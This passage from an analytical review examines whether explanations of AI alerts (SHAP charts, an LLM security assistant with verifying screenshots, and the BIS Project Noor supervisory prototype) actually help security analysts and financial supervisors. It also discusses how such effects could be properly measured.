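The analysts did not think either kind of alert would be faster to analyse. They found the rule easy to understand but rigid. The network's alerts gave a broader view of the data but required more knowledge, partly because they involved more inputs. One analyst did expect to work faster with the explanations, which pointed to values "I never would have thought of checking". These are opinions about sample alerts, and nobody timed the analysts or checked their decisions.

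Eriksson and Grov had planned to hide the model's details and translate its output into terms analysts already used. But many of the analysts asked for more information about the model as a whole than SHAP and LIME could give, including its past accuracy. They also wanted to know which machines were inside the network and what colleagues had concluded about similar alerts. A developer could supply most of this information without computing attributions.

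### An explanation that analysts rarely opened

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) gave SHAP explanations to a working security team of 11 analysts at a large company. A model labelled suspicious PDF files and macros as malicious, benign or uncertain, and a bar chart showed the ten most influential features. The software logged each analyst's clicks for 36 days before the chart was added and 43 days after.

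The researchers analysed the 17 of 2,834 alerts in that time that became events needing further investigation. Analysts had opened an older explanation tool in two of the nine events before the change, and the new chart in two of the eight events after it. Those four events stayed open for an average of 85 minutes before the change and 724 minutes after it, but one of the later two had been left open for almost a day. Two events in each group are too few to compare the times.

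Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that the chart did not improve accuracy, but their figures measure whether analysts agreed with the model. The analysts agreed in 15 of the 16 events where the model gave a definite answer. The study also provides little evidence about the other 2,817 alerts, where a quick explanation might have helped analysts dismiss a false alarm.

Analysts made little use of the chart, which was in a separate program, inside a menu they had to expand. Some had also missed the training. But the researchers came to believe that a better location would not have been enough. Analysts had to decide whether a file was dangerous, and they could usually do that faster by using the file itself and their other tools than by studying one detector's reasoning. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists similar obstacles,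 including poor links with analysts' other tools and explanations that don't correspond to security concepts.

The model's maintainers were more interested. They look for wrong predictions to retrain the model, which is the debugging use that Fok and Weld suggested. In interviews, all three maintainers said that the chart did not show how confident the model was in its answer. Only one of the 11 analysts filled in the one-off questionnaire, so it was no help in finding out what they thought.

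### Screenshots that analysts could check

In a newer deployment, security analysts relied heavily on an AI once they could check its work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university's security team, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The researchers built an assistant that investigates alerts raised by a detection system. A language model looks up the addresses and devices involved, then drafts the report that an analyst would otherwise write. The assistant collects evidence on whether an alert is right, but doesn't explain why the detection system raised it.

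The assistant's first version described its findings correctly in text, but analysts would not accept them, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. In the first four weeks, they used the assistant on only three alerts, about 1% of the team's total. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of the source for each lookup. Analysts had always put such screenshots in their own reports, and the language model, which produced only text, could not have invented them. Use rose to 48% of the team's alerts in the final four weeks.

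The screenshots probably account for much of the improvement, since the researchers saw attitudes change as soon as the screenshots appeared. They don't account for all of it, because analysts also had a clearer report layout for most of the last four weeks and had learned to write their own instructions for the assistant.

Six analysts used the assistant on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. They kept at least part of its text in 91% of their final reports, but their verdict matched the assistant's in only 67%. The assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned a type of private connection that students on that network often set up. The assistant lacked this information, so the analysts were right to use its evidence and still close the alerts.

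Banstola and colleagues take the edits as a sign that analysts did not trust the assistant blindly. One analyst also caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from. But no independent expert reinvestigated the alerts, so nobody knows how many mistakes the analysts missed. Screenshots can also be genuine but irrelevant to the case, as a screenshot of one malware lookup would have been. The assistant looked up a sample that the alert mentioned only as background, and reported it as if it were on the affected computer.

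The claimed time saving of 30% to 50% rests on a weak comparison. The software recorded how long each alert took with the assistant, but the figures for manual work are the analysts' own estimates:

| Analyst | Alerts | Median time with the assistant | Analyst's estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of alert |
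| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine alert, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

The recorded times include interruptions, which makes the assistant look slower than it was. But analysts chose which alerts to give it and may have picked those it handled well. For A5, the figures don't clearly show a saving. Any time saved was mostly on collecting evidence and drafting reports, which took up far more of the analysts' day than the judgement did.

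### Claims of faster review

Companies that sell AI tools often promise more than these studies support. Weights & Biases' *Enhancing cybersecurity with explainable AI* claims that explanations reduce false positives and improve response times, but it doesn't compare teams with and without them. The first claim is also doubtful because an explanation doesn't change the score, so it can reduce false positives only if someone uses it to improve the model or dismiss flags. WWT's *Better AI, Not Less AI* presents explanations as the answer to analysts' lack of trust but gives no figures.

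Researchers also assume that explanations save time or increase trust. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) describes explanations that shorten the time to confirm an alert as extremely valuable, but does not measure their effect on that time. In the title of their paper on PROVEX, Dhanuka and Rastogi promise greater analyst trust, but they leave studies with analysts to future work.

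The accounts from banks and AI laboratories described earlier have the same gap. The account of the money-mule system includes no timings, and Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts did not test whether people refuse dangerous commands more often when they see a reason for the warning.

The missing test is simple to describe. A bank would randomly assign flags to two groups, show the same score and the same evidence in both, and add the explanation in only one. It would then compare total time, including escalations, along with both kinds of error. The number of flags needed in each group is roughly

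$$n = 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where σ is the typical spread of review times and δ is the smallest saving worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a saving of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If the spread is 50 seconds and the bank cares about a saving of 5 seconds, it needs 1,600 flags in each group, or less than a third of the queue of 10,890. Checking for harm takes longer. At 8% correct flags, each group would contain only about 130 real cases, too few to notice a modest rise in missed fraud.

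### Why people trust or distrust a monitor

Explanations tend to get good ratings in questionnaires. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP charts on seven questions, with average scores from 3.60 to 4.60. The paper states that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit. Such ratings are often the only human evidence available. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of sepsis models, found 64 studies that used explanation methods, most often SHAP, but few that connected the explanations to what clinicians did.

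High ratings also don't show that the explanation created the trust. Before their field study, Nyre-Yu and colleagues ran an experiment with a broader group, who often agreed with the AI regardless of the explanation. The number of features shown made no significant difference. The security team already trusted its model, and the researchers could not separate trust in the new chart from trust in the system around it. In the fraud trials, real explanations raised analysts' confidence without measurably improving their decisions.

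Eriksson and Grov cite an earlier study of security tools in which an analyst lost trust in a system that gave only a score, with no explanation. Whether the analyst was right to lose trust depends on how accurate the tool had been, which a score alone doesn't show. An analyst who knew that 40% of alerts with that score had been real would have a basis for relying on it, even without knowing what caused the latest alert.

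An explanation can also lower trust if it doesn't prove its claims, as happened with the first version of the security assistant. The analysts who rejected its text were wrong about those findings, but their caution was sensible because a language model can invent a lookup result that reads exactly like a real one. The screenshots then justifiably raised trust because they helped analysts distinguish real results from invented ones. The fraud analysts also had good reason to give the information low ratings when it included fake explanations.

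*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* recommends recording which explanations an analyst viewed before acting, as evidence of due diligence. Click records can show that nobody opens a tool, as Nyre-Yu and colleagues found, but they are weak evidence that somebody understood an explanation. Analysts who know their clicks will be used as evidence may also open every chart without reading it.

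Who delivers a result may matter more to patients than the method behind it. *Barriers to and Facilitators of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Health Care*, a review of earlier research, cites a study in which patients were more confident in AI when a clinician also interpreted its output. Other patients preferred to deal with an AI alone when the subject was embarrassing. A cardholder whose bank has blocked a payment, by contrast, may care less about the reason than about a quick way to correct the mistake.

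### Project Noor

Financial supervisors have to judge models built by other organisations, often using explanations that those organisations supply. *Project Noor* (2025), from the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), aims to give supervisors their own tools. The hub's Hong Kong centre leads the project with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, and the hub has also listed the Saudi Central Bank as a partner.

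The partners plan a prototype that combines explanation methods with risk analysis. A supervisor could use it to see which factors influenced a decision, how much changing them would affect the decision, and whether a bank treats similar customers alike. The prototype is meant to work in a controlled setting and protect private data. Banks would remain responsible for explaining their own models, and the project does not aim to set a standard for them.

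The hub last updated its description of Noor on 18 August 2025, when it listed the project as ongoing and gave no results. The hub suggests that customers could eventually receive clearer reasons for credit decisions and fraud alerts, but banks would have to change what they tell people. A more direct test of the prototype would give supervisors several models, some with a hidden flaw such as a bias against older customers, and count how many flaws they find with and without the tools. The testers would know the right answers because they had planted the flaws, whereas supervisors lack those answers when they examine a real bank's explanations.
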